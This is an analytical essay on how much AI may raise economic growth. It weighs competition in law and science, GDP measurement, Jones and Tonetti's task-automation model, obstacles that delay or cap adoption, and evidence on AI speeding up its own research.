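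*AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) distinguishes legal outputs, such as motions and contracts, from outcomes, such as a settled dispute. Clients want outcomes, and in a lawsuit the outcome often depends on having better lawyers than the other side. If AI lets both sides write ten times as many motions, neither gains an advantage, and both may pay for much more work.

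Something similar may have happened when documents became digital. In American lawsuits, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery. Software made these documents easier to search, but there were also far more of them, and lawyers could raise an opponent's costs by requesting or handing over too much. One trade association of defence lawyers estimated that parties produced over a thousand pages for every page used at trial. Large companies reported that their average annual costs for major litigation rose from $66 million in 2000 to $115 million in 2008. Curl and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence on discovery is limited, and many other things could have raised those costs.

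Merger agreements have also grown longer, from 35 pages in 1996 to 88 in 2016. Some of the extra pages may be worth having, since the legal scholar John Coates considers them a valuable response to new risks. But people still have to read them, and to judge the extra lawsuits that AI makes cheap to file. If societies want people to keep doing this work, human reading speed will limit the gains from AI even after drafting becomes free.

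Some parts of law also aren't competitive. A better will for one family doesn't make another family's worse. In American debt collection cases, more than 70% of defendants lose because they never respond, often to claims with little merit. AI could help many of them, although rules against practising law without a licence may prevent this. Curl and colleagues conclude that the end state could differ greatly depending on how the profession and the courts respond, so their argument supports bounded change only if institutions stay much as they are.

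Science matters more for the endpoint, because new ideas are the most plausible source of a lasting growth effect. In *Could AI slow science?*, Narayanan and Kapoor write that the number of papers published each year rose 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress by any available measure stayed constant or slowed. They suggest that the growth in the number of papers is part of the cause. When there are too many papers to read, scientists fall back on the famous ones, and unusual ideas go unnoticed. Universities also reward researchers for publishing often, which discourages risky projects that might take years and yield a single paper. AI could make both problems worse because it makes papers easier to write.

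If this is right, Arnon's decision to leave out innovation may not matter much. But progress in science is hard to measure. One study that Narayanan and Kapoor cite uses citation patterns to identify disruptive papers, and it classes AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts protein structures, as not disruptive. Scientists could also benefit from AI without winning more attention for their papers. A company that uses AI to find a better battery material can sell the battery whether or not anyone reads its papers.

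Competition cancels out less of the gain from AI in the wider economy than in either example. People compete for court victories, academic jobs and advertising space, but they also want houses, food and medical care, and producing those more cheaply makes them better off. Competition can therefore explain why AI might disappoint in some professions. It could explain a small effect on the whole economy only if much more work were competitive in this way, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't estimate how much is.

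### What GDP leaves out

One objection to all these estimates is that GDP is the wrong measure. It mostly counts what people pay for, so a free chatbot that saves someone an afternoon of frustration may hardly register, and an extra year of healthy life hardly registers either.

The objection that GDP misses the benefits of free AI services is weaker than it looks, because the 2% growth record also leaves out the benefits of earlier free services, such as radio programmes and web searches. AI would break the pattern only if its free benefits were unusually large compared with what people pay for. That is possible, but a long list of useful free services isn't enough to show it.

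GDP can also overstate the benefits. Acemoglu uses a study which found that people will pay to use Instagram and TikTok when others do, but would prefer that nobody used them. He roughly estimates from its results that $53 of monthly revenue per user comes with $19 of harm. At that ratio, similar AI products that added 2% to GDP would leave people 0.72% worse off. He calls the exercise very speculative, and most uses of AI may be nothing like social media. He also notes that extra investment in AI can raise GDP more than it benefits people, because the money comes out of consumption.

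Health is a much more serious problem for the argument that change will be bounded. Conversable Economist suggests that AI-based research might give the average person several more decades of healthy life, and that such gains could matter more than AI's effect on growth. A standard way to value them is by what people will pay to avoid a risk of death. Jones uses a value of $10 million per life, which makes avoiding a 1% risk of death worth $100,000, more than a year's GDP per person. He applies this to the dangers of AI, but it works equally well for medical benefits. By this measure, a treatment that removed a 1% risk of death for everyone would be worth more than 25 years of the entire gain that Arnon projects for 2075.

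Defenders of bounded change can reply that medical progress still depends on slow trials and crowded scientific fields. Bloom and colleagues found that each researcher was achieving less in medicine, among other areas. But these obstacles are a reason to expect slow or uncertain health gains, and the estimates of cheaper office work don't measure how large those gains could become. If AI helped people live many years longer, few people would call its overall effect modest, even if output in 2075 were only a few per cent higher than it would have been without AI.

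## Whether some essential work must stay human

Arnon's formula can't show what would happen if AI made a large part of the economy's work almost free, because the gain would then depend on how far cheap work can make up for work that stays slow and expensive. Charles Jones and his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti model this in detail in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). They assume that production takes many different tasks, all of them essential. They label their March draft preliminary, and its main numbers had changed since January.

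They call these tasks weak links because production cannot do without them and they limit total output however productive the other tasks become. The economist Michael Kremer named an early version of this theory after the O-ring, a type of rubber seal. The space shuttle Challenger was lost in 1986 because an O-ring became brittle in the cold, and a better engine would not have saved it.

How much weak links limit output depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If σ is 0, tasks are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. If σ is between 0 and 1, more of one task helps a little, but no amount of it can replace another. If σ is 1 or above, this limit disappears, and a machine infinitely good at a single task would make output infinite.

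### The gain from making some work free

Suppose machines become infinitely productive at one group of tasks and nothing else changes. Let *M* be the output of those tasks and *N* the output of all the others. Total output *Y* then satisfies

*Y*<sup>−*r*</sup> = *a* × *N*<sup>−*r*</sup> + *b* × *M*<sup>−*r*</sup>

where *a* and *b* are fixed weights and *r* = (1 − σ)/σ, which is positive when σ is below 1. In a competitive economy, each term's part of the total equals that group's share of GDP. Call the share of the machines' group *s*. As *M* grows towards infinity, its term shrinks to zero and leaves only the *N* term, which was 1 − *s* of the original total. Solving for *Y* shows that output has risen by a factor of

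(1/(1 − *s*))<sup>σ/(1 − σ)</sup>

When σ is 0.5, the arithmetic is the same as for average speed on a journey with several stages. If a stage that takes 2% of the travel time becomes instantaneous, the other 98% remains, so average speed rises by about 2%.

Jones and Tonetti apply the formula to software, which is about 2% of US GDP, and to cognitive work, which they define as anything a remote worker could do on a computer. Workers earn about two thirds of GDP, and Jones and Tonetti assume that half of this pays for cognitive work. They also consider an economy in which machines do 95% of all work. The gains depend heavily on σ:

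| σ | Software (2% of GDP) | Cognitive work (one third of GDP) | Nearly everything (95% of GDP) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.5% more output | 11% more | 2.1 times the output |
| 0.3 | 0.9% more | 19% more | 3.6 times |
| 0.5 | 2% more | 50% more | 20 times |
| 0.75 | 6% more | 3.4 times the output | 8,000 times |

The March draft uses a σ of 0.3 and gives the gain from cognitive work as 18%, although the formula yields 19%. In January, with σ at 0.5, the same calculation gave 50%. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) also reports a 19% gain, from Jones's published article, but in that article cognitive labour makes up half of all inputs. With that share, the formula yields 19% if σ is 0.2, the value that Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, cites from a later draft. If both reports are right, Jones now assumes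 that AI can take over more of the economy but that the remaining work holds output back more.

All of these gains are level effects, but they differ enormously in size. Free software would barely raise GDP. Free labour for 95% of the economy would make output 3.6 times as large, even with σ at 0.3. Spread over fifty years, that gain would add about 2.7 percentage points to annual growth, more than six times what steam added at its peak. Growth would then fall to the rate at which people improve at the last 5%. A permanent core of human work would therefore keep AI's effects modest only if that core were a large part of the economy or the rest of the economy were a very poor substitute for it.

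The formula may also understate the gains, because it leaves the output of the remaining tasks unchanged. If machines did all cognitive work, the people and equipment now doing it could move to the remaining tasks. If they were as productive as those already there, the output of those tasks would rise by half, and the total gain would be 78% instead of 19%. In the 95% example, output would be 72 times as large instead of 3.6 times. Few accountants would be as productive as existing electricians, so the actual gain probably lies between these figures. Jones and Tonetti's simulations of the future do let workers move, and treat them as interchangeable.

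### Why past growth needed machines to take on new tasks

Before they simulate the future, Jones and Tonetti estimate how much automation has contributed to American growth since 1950. In their model, a firm replaces a worker with a machine as soon as the two cost the same, so it saves nothing at first. The firm benefits later because the machine keeps getting better at the task, while a person would hardly have improved. For example, Jones and Tonetti doubt that a graduate without a computer is much better at inverting matrices today than one was in 1950.

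They estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. Capital earned about 35% of income over the period, so this faster improvement applied to about 35% of the economy. Improvements in people's own work and all other sources together contributed about −0.1 points. Annual TFP growth was therefore about

−0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6 ≈ 1.2%

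If firms had used machines only for the tasks machines did in 1950, the private business sector would have lost at least 87% of its TFP growth. Machines would still have improved, but at tasks that were already cheap and were becoming a trivial part of the economy. Growth continued because firms kept finding new tasks for machines. By Jones and Tonetti's count, machines did about a third of tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Long-run growth depends on whether machines can take over the rest.

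### Three ways automation could end

In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, automation leads to more automation. Firms and governments spend part of output on research, which produces ideas that improve machines. Better machines take over more tasks in both production and research, and the larger output funds more research. Weak links slow every step.

Jones and Tonetti simulate three outcomes: machines eventually do every task, people always do 3% of tasks, or the human share shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. They simulate each outcome under two assumptions. The first continues the pattern of the whole private business sector, where machines' lead over people grew by 3.6 points a year. The second assumes that machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where that lead grew by 9.5 points a year.

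| Human share of tasks | Capital share of income | If AI continues past patterns | If all machines improve like computers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Falls to zero | Rises to 100% | Growth eventually explodes | Income becomes infinite before 2060 |
| Stays at 3% | Falls to zero | Growth rises, then falls to about 0.5% a year | Growth rises much faster, then falls to about 0.5% a year |
| Shrinks towards zero | Settles at about 36% | Growth slowly approaches 19% a year | Income becomes infinite by about 2060 |

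If AI continues past patterns, growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075, whether a transformation eventually follows or the change stays modest. Income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would have been at constant growth. These estimates have changed between versions. Jones and Tonetti put the gain by 2060 at 19% in their January slides, *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026). Balsinde (2026), in *Past Automation and Future AI*, summarises a February seminar in which the full-automation case reached infinite income about two centuries from now. But no version produces a dramatic change in the first few decades with these inputs.

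If every industry improves at the computer industry's pace, growth passes 6% by 2030 and nears 10% by 2040, when income per person is about 2.4 times what it would have been at 2% growth. In slides from May, Jones puts growth in 2040 at 13%. The simulation begins in 2020 with growth already at 4.2%, so its dates make sense only if every industry had started to improve like computing by then. It is more useful as a description of the forty years after such a change than as a forecast for 2060.

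The simulations produce infinite income, which is impossible in practice, because they leave out whatever would stop growth first. Conversable Economist points out that AI can't create more land or natural resources. The result means that if machines can do all the work, a shortage of human labour no longer holds back growth.

The capital share is the part of national income that goes to owners of machines, software, buildings and other capital. If machines do every task, the owners receive all the income. But if people always do 3% of tasks, machines' work becomes so abundant that it earns almost nothing, and nearly all income goes to the people doing that 3%. That would be good for workers as a group, but it assumes that everyone can do the remaining work.

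Jones similarly thinks that automating even 75% of an individual job's tasks can raise its pay. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but there are now more radiologists and they earn more. Reading scans is only part of their work. Jones expects Uber drivers' wages to fall because AI may take over all of their tasks.

If 3% of tasks stay human permanently, automation can raise output per worker only so far in the model. Its equations imply that going from 81% of tasks automated to 97% would eventually multiply output per worker by about 18, leaving aside workers' own slow improvement and changes in other productivity. If that took 150 years, growth would average about 2% a year, which is what Americans are used to. If it took fifty years, growth would average almost 6% a year, which would not be a modest change. The same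 3% is therefore compatible with either ordinary growth or a transformation, depending on how fast machines take over the other tasks.

### How the results depend on uncertain inputs

The weakest input is the history of automation. Jones and Tonetti considered hiring research assistants to trace it through each industry's literature, but used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool instead. For each industry, the tool listed 100 or 150 essential tasks that people could in principle do, then estimated how far machines had taken over each task in different years. The average across tasks gave the share done by machines, and changes in that share gave the automation rate. On this measure, machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year in the private business sector and 4.2% in computers.

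Jones and Tonetti call this a "heroic measurement" and plan to refine the instructions and repeat the exercise many times to see how much the answers vary. The March version still has flaws. The printed instructions for the car industry, for example, tell ChatGPT to consider what fraction of farms had automated each task. A more serious problem is that there is no agreed way to divide an economy into tasks. "Run the factory" could be one task or fifty, and the share of tasks that machines do depends on that choice.

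The results depend heavily on ChatGPT's estimate of the automation rate. If the true rate was half that estimate, the lower bound on how much faster machines improve than people would fall from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1, and the data would no longer show that rapid improvement in machines caused most past growth.

The claim that σ is below 1 has better evidence. Most studies of how easily firms replace workers with capital find an elasticity below 1. Jones and Tonetti cite a survey of such studies with a preferred estimate of 0.3, and newer estimates between 0.4 and 0.7. They argue that these are upper limits for σ, because a firm that replaces workers with capital can also change which tasks its machines do. Computing's small share of income also supports the claim. That share fell from about 4.3% during the dot-com boom to 3.0%, but it would have risen as computing got cheaper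 if computing could easily replace other inputs.

But the gain from AI varies widely across the range from 0.2 to 0.7. In the table of one-time gains, raising σ from 0.2 to 0.5 increases the gain from free cognitive work from 11% to 50%. All the evidence also comes from technologies that did a limited set of things. People sometimes get round a scarce task by changing the product, as banks did when customers moved online and no longer needed a teller. If AI makes such redesigns easier, σ could be higher than it has been.

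Jones and Tonetti assume, without measuring it, that people get 0.5% better at their tasks each year. This assumption matters most when some tasks stay human, because growth eventually falls to that rate. Output takes about 140 years to double at 0.5% growth, compared with about 70 years at 1%.

The assumption also affects the case in which the human share shrinks towards zero. The outcome there depends on a number, Φ, that measures how strongly growth feeds on itself. At 1 or above, growth explodes if the population is growing. Below 1, it settles at

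Φ × *n*/(1 − Φ)

where *n* is population growth. Jones and Tonetti calculate a Φ of 0.95 when AI continues past patterns. With population growth of 1%, long-run growth is therefore 0.95 × 1%/0.05, or 19%. They also give an approximation for Φ:

Φ ≈ (*h* + *x*/(1 − σ))/*g*

Here *h* is people's annual improvement, *x* is the automation rate and *g* is current growth in total output. With values of 0.5%, 1.7% and 3% respectively, Φ is about 1. If people improve by 1% a year instead, Φ is about 1.1 and growth explodes. If machines take over new tasks at half the measured rate, Φ is about 0.6 and long-run growth is just over 1%. Small errors in these poorly measured inputs can therefore change the predicted outcome from explosive growth to growth slower than today's.

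If the population stopped growing, the formula would give no long-run growth for any Φ below 1, so Hanson's worry about falling populations applies to this model too.

Even the mild acceleration to 2.5% comes partly from an assumption. Jones and Tonetti's model matches past data only if productivity from sources other than machines and workers fell by 0.6% a year. They assume this drag slowly fades to zero, which by itself raises growth. The total rise in growth by 2075 is only half a percentage point.

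### Digital workers, joint production and earlier robots

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) says the model is a reasonable account of past automation but has "nothing particularly 'AI'" about it. He would add digital workers as a separate input, with their own investment and rate of improvement. The economy's supply of workers could then grow much faster than its population.

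Machines in the model can already replace people completely at a task, so a digital accountant is in one sense just another machine. Unlike a combine harvester, though, a system that could learn most jobs might take over very different tasks in quick succession. This could make automation much faster than anything in Jones and Tonetti's data. It would remove the limit on long-run growth only if digital workers could also do the last tasks left to people. If people must do 3% of the work, the limit would remain however many digital workers there were.

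Coey's point about joint production matters more for the endpoint. In the model, either a person or a machine does a task, and better machines never make anyone more productive at a task that stays human. Coey suggests that people and AI may often do the hardest tasks together. A nurse who spends the night with a confused patient might use AI to notice pain or predict a fall, and so care for more patients safely. If AI keeps improving that kind of help, growth would fall only to the rate at which people with AI improve, which could be much higher than 0.5% a year.

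Jones and Tonetti don't appear to have answered Coey publicly, but their method suggests a partial reply. They ask ChatGPT to split partly automated tasks into smaller ones, so monitoring the patient would count as a machine's task and calming the patient as a person's. This works when the parts are separate, but less well when the machine's contribution changes how well the person does the rest, as good advice does.

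Coey also questions whether research will keep working as it has. Jones and Tonetti assume, from studies of past innovation, that new ideas get much harder to find as knowledge accumulates, but Coey thinks AI may help scientists find and combine earlier work. The model's parameter φ describes how existing knowledge affects the search for new ideas, and Jones and Tonetti set it at −2. If AI raised it to −1, Φ would go from 0.95 to about 1.4, enough for growth to explode even if some human work remained, as long as its share kept shrinking. The model also treats all ideas alike, so it can't represent AI research that specifically improves AI. Coey concedes that proposing such changes is much easier than building a model with them.

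McCluskey instead disputes the model's assumptions. He largely accepts its structure, and expects it would produce his forecast if he put in his own assumptions. He thinks robots will be able to do general physical work as well as a typical person by around 2030. Growth would then reach at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario he saw Jones present. In his view, energy and other physical limits would still slow the economy, but a shortage of human labour mostly wouldn't.

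McCluskey is right that Jones and Tonetti's data, which end between 2017 and 2023 depending on the industry, could hardly show the effects of recent AI. As evidence of a break, he cites measurements by the research organisation METR, which show AI systems completing steadily longer tasks. But METR mainly tests software work. He bases his claim that the trend extends to physical work on progress in robot dexterity and on his view that the remaining problems are ordinary hardware engineering.

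In the model, the rise McCluskey expects, from 81% of tasks automated in 2023 to 97% in 2030, would require machines to take over almost a quarter of the remaining human tasks every year. That is more than ten times the historical rate for the whole economy and over five times the rate in computers. Even if robots could do the work in 2030, they would have to be cheap, plentiful and legal before firms used them everywhere. If McCluskey is right about capability and Narayanan and Kapoor are right about diffusion, full automation would come, but later than McCluskey expects.

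### Work that is both essential and permanently human

Human work can limit growth forever only if some tasks are both essential and permanently human. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing work such as helping a dementia patient through a bad night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class, negotiating a delicate business deal and playing professional sport for at least several decades.

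Rewiring buildings is essential because an economy can't run without working ones. Robots aren't yet skilled enough to do it, but nothing in the task requires a human. In professional sport, spectators may always want to watch people, but an economy could grow very rich without paid athletes. McCluskey similarly suggests that dementia care and sport may stay human without slowing growth, because expanding industry doesn't need them.

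His argument works for the output of factories and power stations, but less well for GDP. Suppose goods become almost free, while people still want human teachers and carers. Households would then spend most of their income on teaching and care. Because GDP growth gives more weight to what people spend more on, it would slow towards the rate at which teachers and carers improve. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol. People would have far more goods than today, but GDP growth would look unimpressive.

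Caring for children and frail old people is perhaps the essential work most likely to stay human permanently. But that is partly because people prefer human carers, and preferences can change. Some people may come to prefer a patient machine to an overworked stranger, especially if the machine costs a tenth as much.

Another candidate is the work that Narayanan and Kapoor call AI control. If laws always require a person to approve certain decisions, that work will stay human however good the systems become. If an engineer can never safely approve more than ten designs a day, her reading speed becomes a weak link. But if better tools let her approve ten a day this year, twenty in a few years and a hundred later, the work stays human and output can keep growing.

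## Whether the limits on AI delay its effects or cap them

An engineer who can approve only ten designs a day holds AI back for as long as she has to read each one closely herself. Each limit that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to slow AI down likewise delays its effects if the limit eventually goes away, but caps them if it persists or something keeps renewing it.

Suppose that various obstacles keep AI out of 40% of the work it could otherwise do. In one economy, a tenth of the work that is still blocked opens up each year. In another, half of the blocked work opens up twice as fast, but the other half never does. The share of work closed to AI would then be:

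| | Today | After 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All the obstacles wear away | 40% | 32% | 24% | 14% | 5% |
| Half of them are permanent | 40% | 33% | 27% | 22% | 20% |

An economy where limits on AI only delay its effects is almost identical at first to one where they cap those effects, so how quickly early obstacles disappear is a poor guide to how many will remain.

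### Which obstacles wear away

Users' habits usually delay AI's effects rather than cap them. Narayanan told the publisher Tim O'Reilly that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users, and fewer than 7% of its paying users, used its reasoning models on a given day, about a year after such models first came out. OpenAI then released GPT-5, which overcame this habit by choosing the model automatically. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* reports that use of reasoning models rose dramatically.

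New models can also bring such obstacles back. Some users were upset when GPT-5 lacked the personality they were used to, and Narayanan described such changes as "a whole new switching cost". If people have to adjust to every new model, learning will always take some effort, although it is hard to see why that effort would stay large.

Reorganisation takes longer, as it did with electrification. Narayanan expects that if AI can write complex business software on request, developers will build a different program for each team instead of selling one to thousands of companies. He thinks this will take decades, almost regardless of how fast AI improves. Competition should eventually complete the change, because new companies can organise this way from the start and older ones must copy them or shrink. Public institutions rarely face that pressure. Narayanan and Kapoor consider institutional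 reform much less certain than changes in users' habits, which tend to be slow but predictable.

Poor reliability is mainly an engineering problem. In a 100-step task where any mistake ruins the result, a system that gets each step right 99% of the time will succeed only 37% of the time. At 99.9%, it will succeed 90% of the time. A small improvement in accuracy per step can therefore make a lot of work possible at once.

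Proving that a system is reliable can take longer than making it reliable. Roughly 1.2 people die on American roads per 100 million miles of driving. A self-driving system would need to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was safer, which would cause a long but temporary delay.

Physical work also mostly delays AI's effects, because robots, power stations and data centres take time to build. O'Reilly gives the example of the car, which needed better roads and tyres, a supply of petrol, and cities with a different layout. Even waiting times that can't be shortened don't necessarily limit the final effect. If a drug takes ten years to get from discovery to approval and AI triples the number of discoveries, approvals will triple ten years later, unless something besides time becomes scarce, such as patients willing to join trials.

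Laws that require a human decision are more likely to impose a cap. They remain until lawmakers repeal them, and the professions they protect have good reasons to oppose repeal. Some of these laws exist because people want someone to be accountable, and greater accuracy doesn't provide that. Narayanan and Kapoor want some limits to last, and write that many of the limits on AI's power are "(and should be)" external to the systems. But a requirement for human approval caps output only if approval stays slow, as with the engineer's designs.

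A preference for dealing with people could either delay AI's effects or cap them. Some of it comes from unfamiliarity with AI, which fades. But a patient who wants comfort from someone who understands what it is to be ill may still want that however good the machines become.

### Technologies that spread late and technologies that stalled

Unfamiliarity slowed the adoption of automatic lifts, but it faded. Push-button lifts existed by the early twentieth century, but American office buildings kept employing operators for decades, partly because passengers felt unsafe without them. In 1945, a strike by operators in New York left office workers stranded and gave building owners a strong reason to switch. The job had almost disappeared by the 1970s.

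Self-driving cars are at an earlier stage. Google started its project in 2009, and Waymo, the company that grew out of it, opened a fully driverless service to the public in the Phoenix area in 2020. In February 2026, Waymo said it was providing more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas, and that its annual total had more than tripled to 15 million in 2025. The technology is still far from widespread, since Americans make hundreds of millions of car trips every day, but its growth now looks much more like the end of a long delay than a permanent limit.

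By contrast, nuclear power's share of the world's electricity has fallen from about 17% in the mid-1990s to about 9% now. American reactors became more expensive as utilities built more of them, partly because regulators changed the safety requirements during construction. New orders had already slowed before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 and practically stopped afterwards. But France built most of its reactors in about fifteen years and still gets around two thirds of its electricity from them, so the technology alone can't explain what happened in America.

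Supersonic airliners did even worse. Concorde carried passengers from 1976 to 2003, but only 14 entered airline service. Concorde used far more fuel per passenger than ordinary jets, and in 1973 the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land because of the noise. In 2025, President Trump ordered regulators to repeal that ban.

Narayanan and Kapoor give air traffic control as an example of an institution that has failed to adapt. They write that it still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the enormous costs of not modernising are now apparent.

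The technologies that spread could be adopted a little at a time. One building could install an automatic lift without waiting for any other, and one city could let Waymo operate while neighbouring cities watched the results. Each success made further adoption easier to justify. By contrast, a nuclear reactor costs billions of dollars before it produces any electricity, and an accident at one plant can make every later plant harder to build. An air traffic control agency has no competitors, has to keep aircraft flying while it replaces its equipment, and may need airlines to replace theirs too.

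Supersonic flight and nuclear power were also easier to give up on when they stalled because both had good alternatives. Passengers could take a slower flight, and utilities could burn coal and gas. Neither technology was therefore a weak link, which limited the cost to the economy.

Most office uses of AI resemble the lift, since a company can try a system with one team and expand from there. Courts, hospitals and government agencies are more like air traffic control. As with nuclear power, a disaster caused by one AI system could also lead governments to restrict many others. A handful of cases can't show how likely this is, especially when they were compared after their outcomes were known. But they do show that a barrier can last fifty years without being permanent, which has the same effect as a cap for someone making plans for the 2040s.

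### Radiology, ten years after Hinton's prediction

In 2016, Hinton thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years. The profession has grown since then, and Narayanan cites projections in his World Bank slides that it will keep growing for decades. He adds that this doesn't seem to be because anyone has identified something radiologists do better than AI, and wonders whether jobs are more than bundles of tasks. If they are, his account of how AI will change work is incomplete.

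Either a temporary or a permanent obstacle could explain why there are more radiologists. Hospitals may still be waiting for approvals, better evidence, or software that works with their existing systems. In that case, employment could eventually fall, as it did for handloom weavers after decades of growth. Or patients and courts may always want a doctor to take responsibility for a diagnosis.

AI may also be increasing the demand for scans. If each radiologist reads twice as many scans but doctors order three times as many, employment rises by half even though the work has changed enormously. Employment alone therefore can't show whether AI's effect on radiology is delayed, capped or already large. Better evidence would be how many scans each radiologist reads and whether health systems let software issue reports without a radiologist.

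### Whether AI can speed up its own development

Unlike lifts and reactors, AI can do research. It might improve itself, and it might also help people remove the other bottlenecks that limit its effects. Jones and Tonetti's model leaves out this second possibility, but Coey expects companies to have strong incentives to direct research at those bottlenecks. As other work gets cheaper, whoever automates the remaining expensive work, or finds a way to do without it, stands to earn more.

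Most evidence about AI's role in AI research comes from the companies themselves. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic estimates that its Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic found no area in which Claude worked fully autonomously. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that there is no standard method for making such estimates and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries risk.

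OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. This measures how much OpenAI uses AI, rather than how much research it gets done as a result, and a very small share can grow 100-fold and still be small. OpenAI also said its model GPT-5.6 Sol had saved researchers several weeks by helping to train a smaller model.

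Anthropic had previously reported no sustained doubling of its pace of progress, but a newer outside study found that the company was close to one. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR, which had access to internal data and staff, found in November that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* gives a range of 1.3 to 3 times the pace between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research but was very unsure of that share.

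The November study is better evidence than Anthropic's own surveys. In an informal poll, some Anthropic employees said that the latest model made them up to 12 times faster. In May, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey in an earlier risk report, partly because the sample was small and because of how the company had framed the questions. But outsiders can't fully check the November study, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most useful. METR also warned that its measure covers easily verified tasks and may exaggerate the models' real improvement, and that progress before the acceleration may have been unusually slow.

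AI has also created new bottlenecks inside Anthropic. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review became the constraint once Claude produced more code. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that Anthropic's agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for a person to respond. A company that builds AI should be unusually good at adapting to it, so other organisations will probably have the same problem for longer.

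### How strong the feedback would have to be

For AI progress to keep accelerating without more researchers or computing power, each improvement has to lead to a further improvement at least as large. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, express this condition as the product of three numbers:

*r* × *e* × *c* > 1

Here *r* is the return to research, or how fast algorithms improve relative to the growth in research effort. *e* is how much one more point of AI capability adds to research effort, and *c* is how many points AI gains when algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient. Capability is measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

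Cunningham and colleagues set *r* at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been growing about threefold a year. They estimate *c* at 6.5. For progress to sustain its own acceleration, *e* would therefore have to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%. They have almost no direct evidence of the value of *e*, so they use a rough comparison. Claude models had gained 16 points since early 2025, and Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive. Even if that report was accurate, which Cunningham and colleagues doubt, each point would have added only about 9% to productivity.

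Feedback can matter a great deal even below the threshold. At 9%, the three numbers multiply to about 0.56, so each improvement leads to another 56% as large, and together they come to about 2.3 times the original improvement. Cunningham and colleagues also think that *e* has been rising, because recent models have helped researchers far more than early ones did.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a similar threshold with a "reproduction number", epidemiologists' term for how many people each infected person infects. When the number is above 1, improvements compound from one development cycle to the next. AI could cross this threshold before anyone noticed faster progress, and progress could also be fast below it. A doubling of Anthropic's pace therefore does not by itself show that self-sustaining acceleration has begun.

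Such an acceleration might also stop early. Suppose training a model splits its computing power equally between two processes, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced the computing power needed for that process to zero, overall efficiency would only double, and gains from that source would then end. Cunningham and colleagues give several other possible bottlenecks, including data and the computing power needed for experiments. In a note published by METR (2026), two of these researchers say the evidence for these bottlenecks is not overwhelming and they can't rule out a rapid, extended acceleration.

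The economic effects depend most on whether AI improves broadly or only at the kind of work that AI research requires. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term, because AI learns fastest where it can easily check its answers, as in software and mathematics. AI could then advance very quickly in those fields but slowly at work like calming a confused patient or rewiring a house.

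### A test on unpublished research

Research also includes work that is hard to check. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. One question was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model that analyses tables is given data unlike its training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for running Claude, and separate computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as if reviewing them for a leading conference.

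The agents did all the engineering, running hundreds of experiments and fixing nearly every technical problem, although 9 of 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents mostly failed through poor judgement. One had planned to explore different approaches for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. Both dropped promising ideas after small, weak tests and spent less than half their budget for the AI model. When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, the agents added caveats instead of rethinking the research. Repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures.

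The test was small, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and had their own ideas about how to answer the questions. Kapoor and Narayanan co-wrote the study, and a negative result supports their thesis. More importantly, Kirgis and colleagues don't know how much progress at the leading companies depends on open-ended research. If most progress comes from repeatedly improving measurable results, agents with poor judgement could still speed it up a lot. That would fit METR's account of Anthropic, where researchers use AI mainly as an assistant.

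### What faster AI research could remove

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that better design can't remove limits outside the system. Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* similarly suggests that many barriers are harder for better models to remove than people assume.

The reply is convincing for laws and for preferences that don't depend on how well AI performs. It is weaker for reliability and physical skill, which better design can improve. Better design can also weaken some external limits. For example, if self-driving cars become much safer than human drivers, cities will find it harder to justify keeping them out.

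But rapid progress could create new obstacles. Cunningham and colleagues cite reports that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. If faster progress makes more people afraid of losing their jobs, or of AI itself, opposition could grow along with AI's capabilities and keep imposing new limits as engineers remove old ones.

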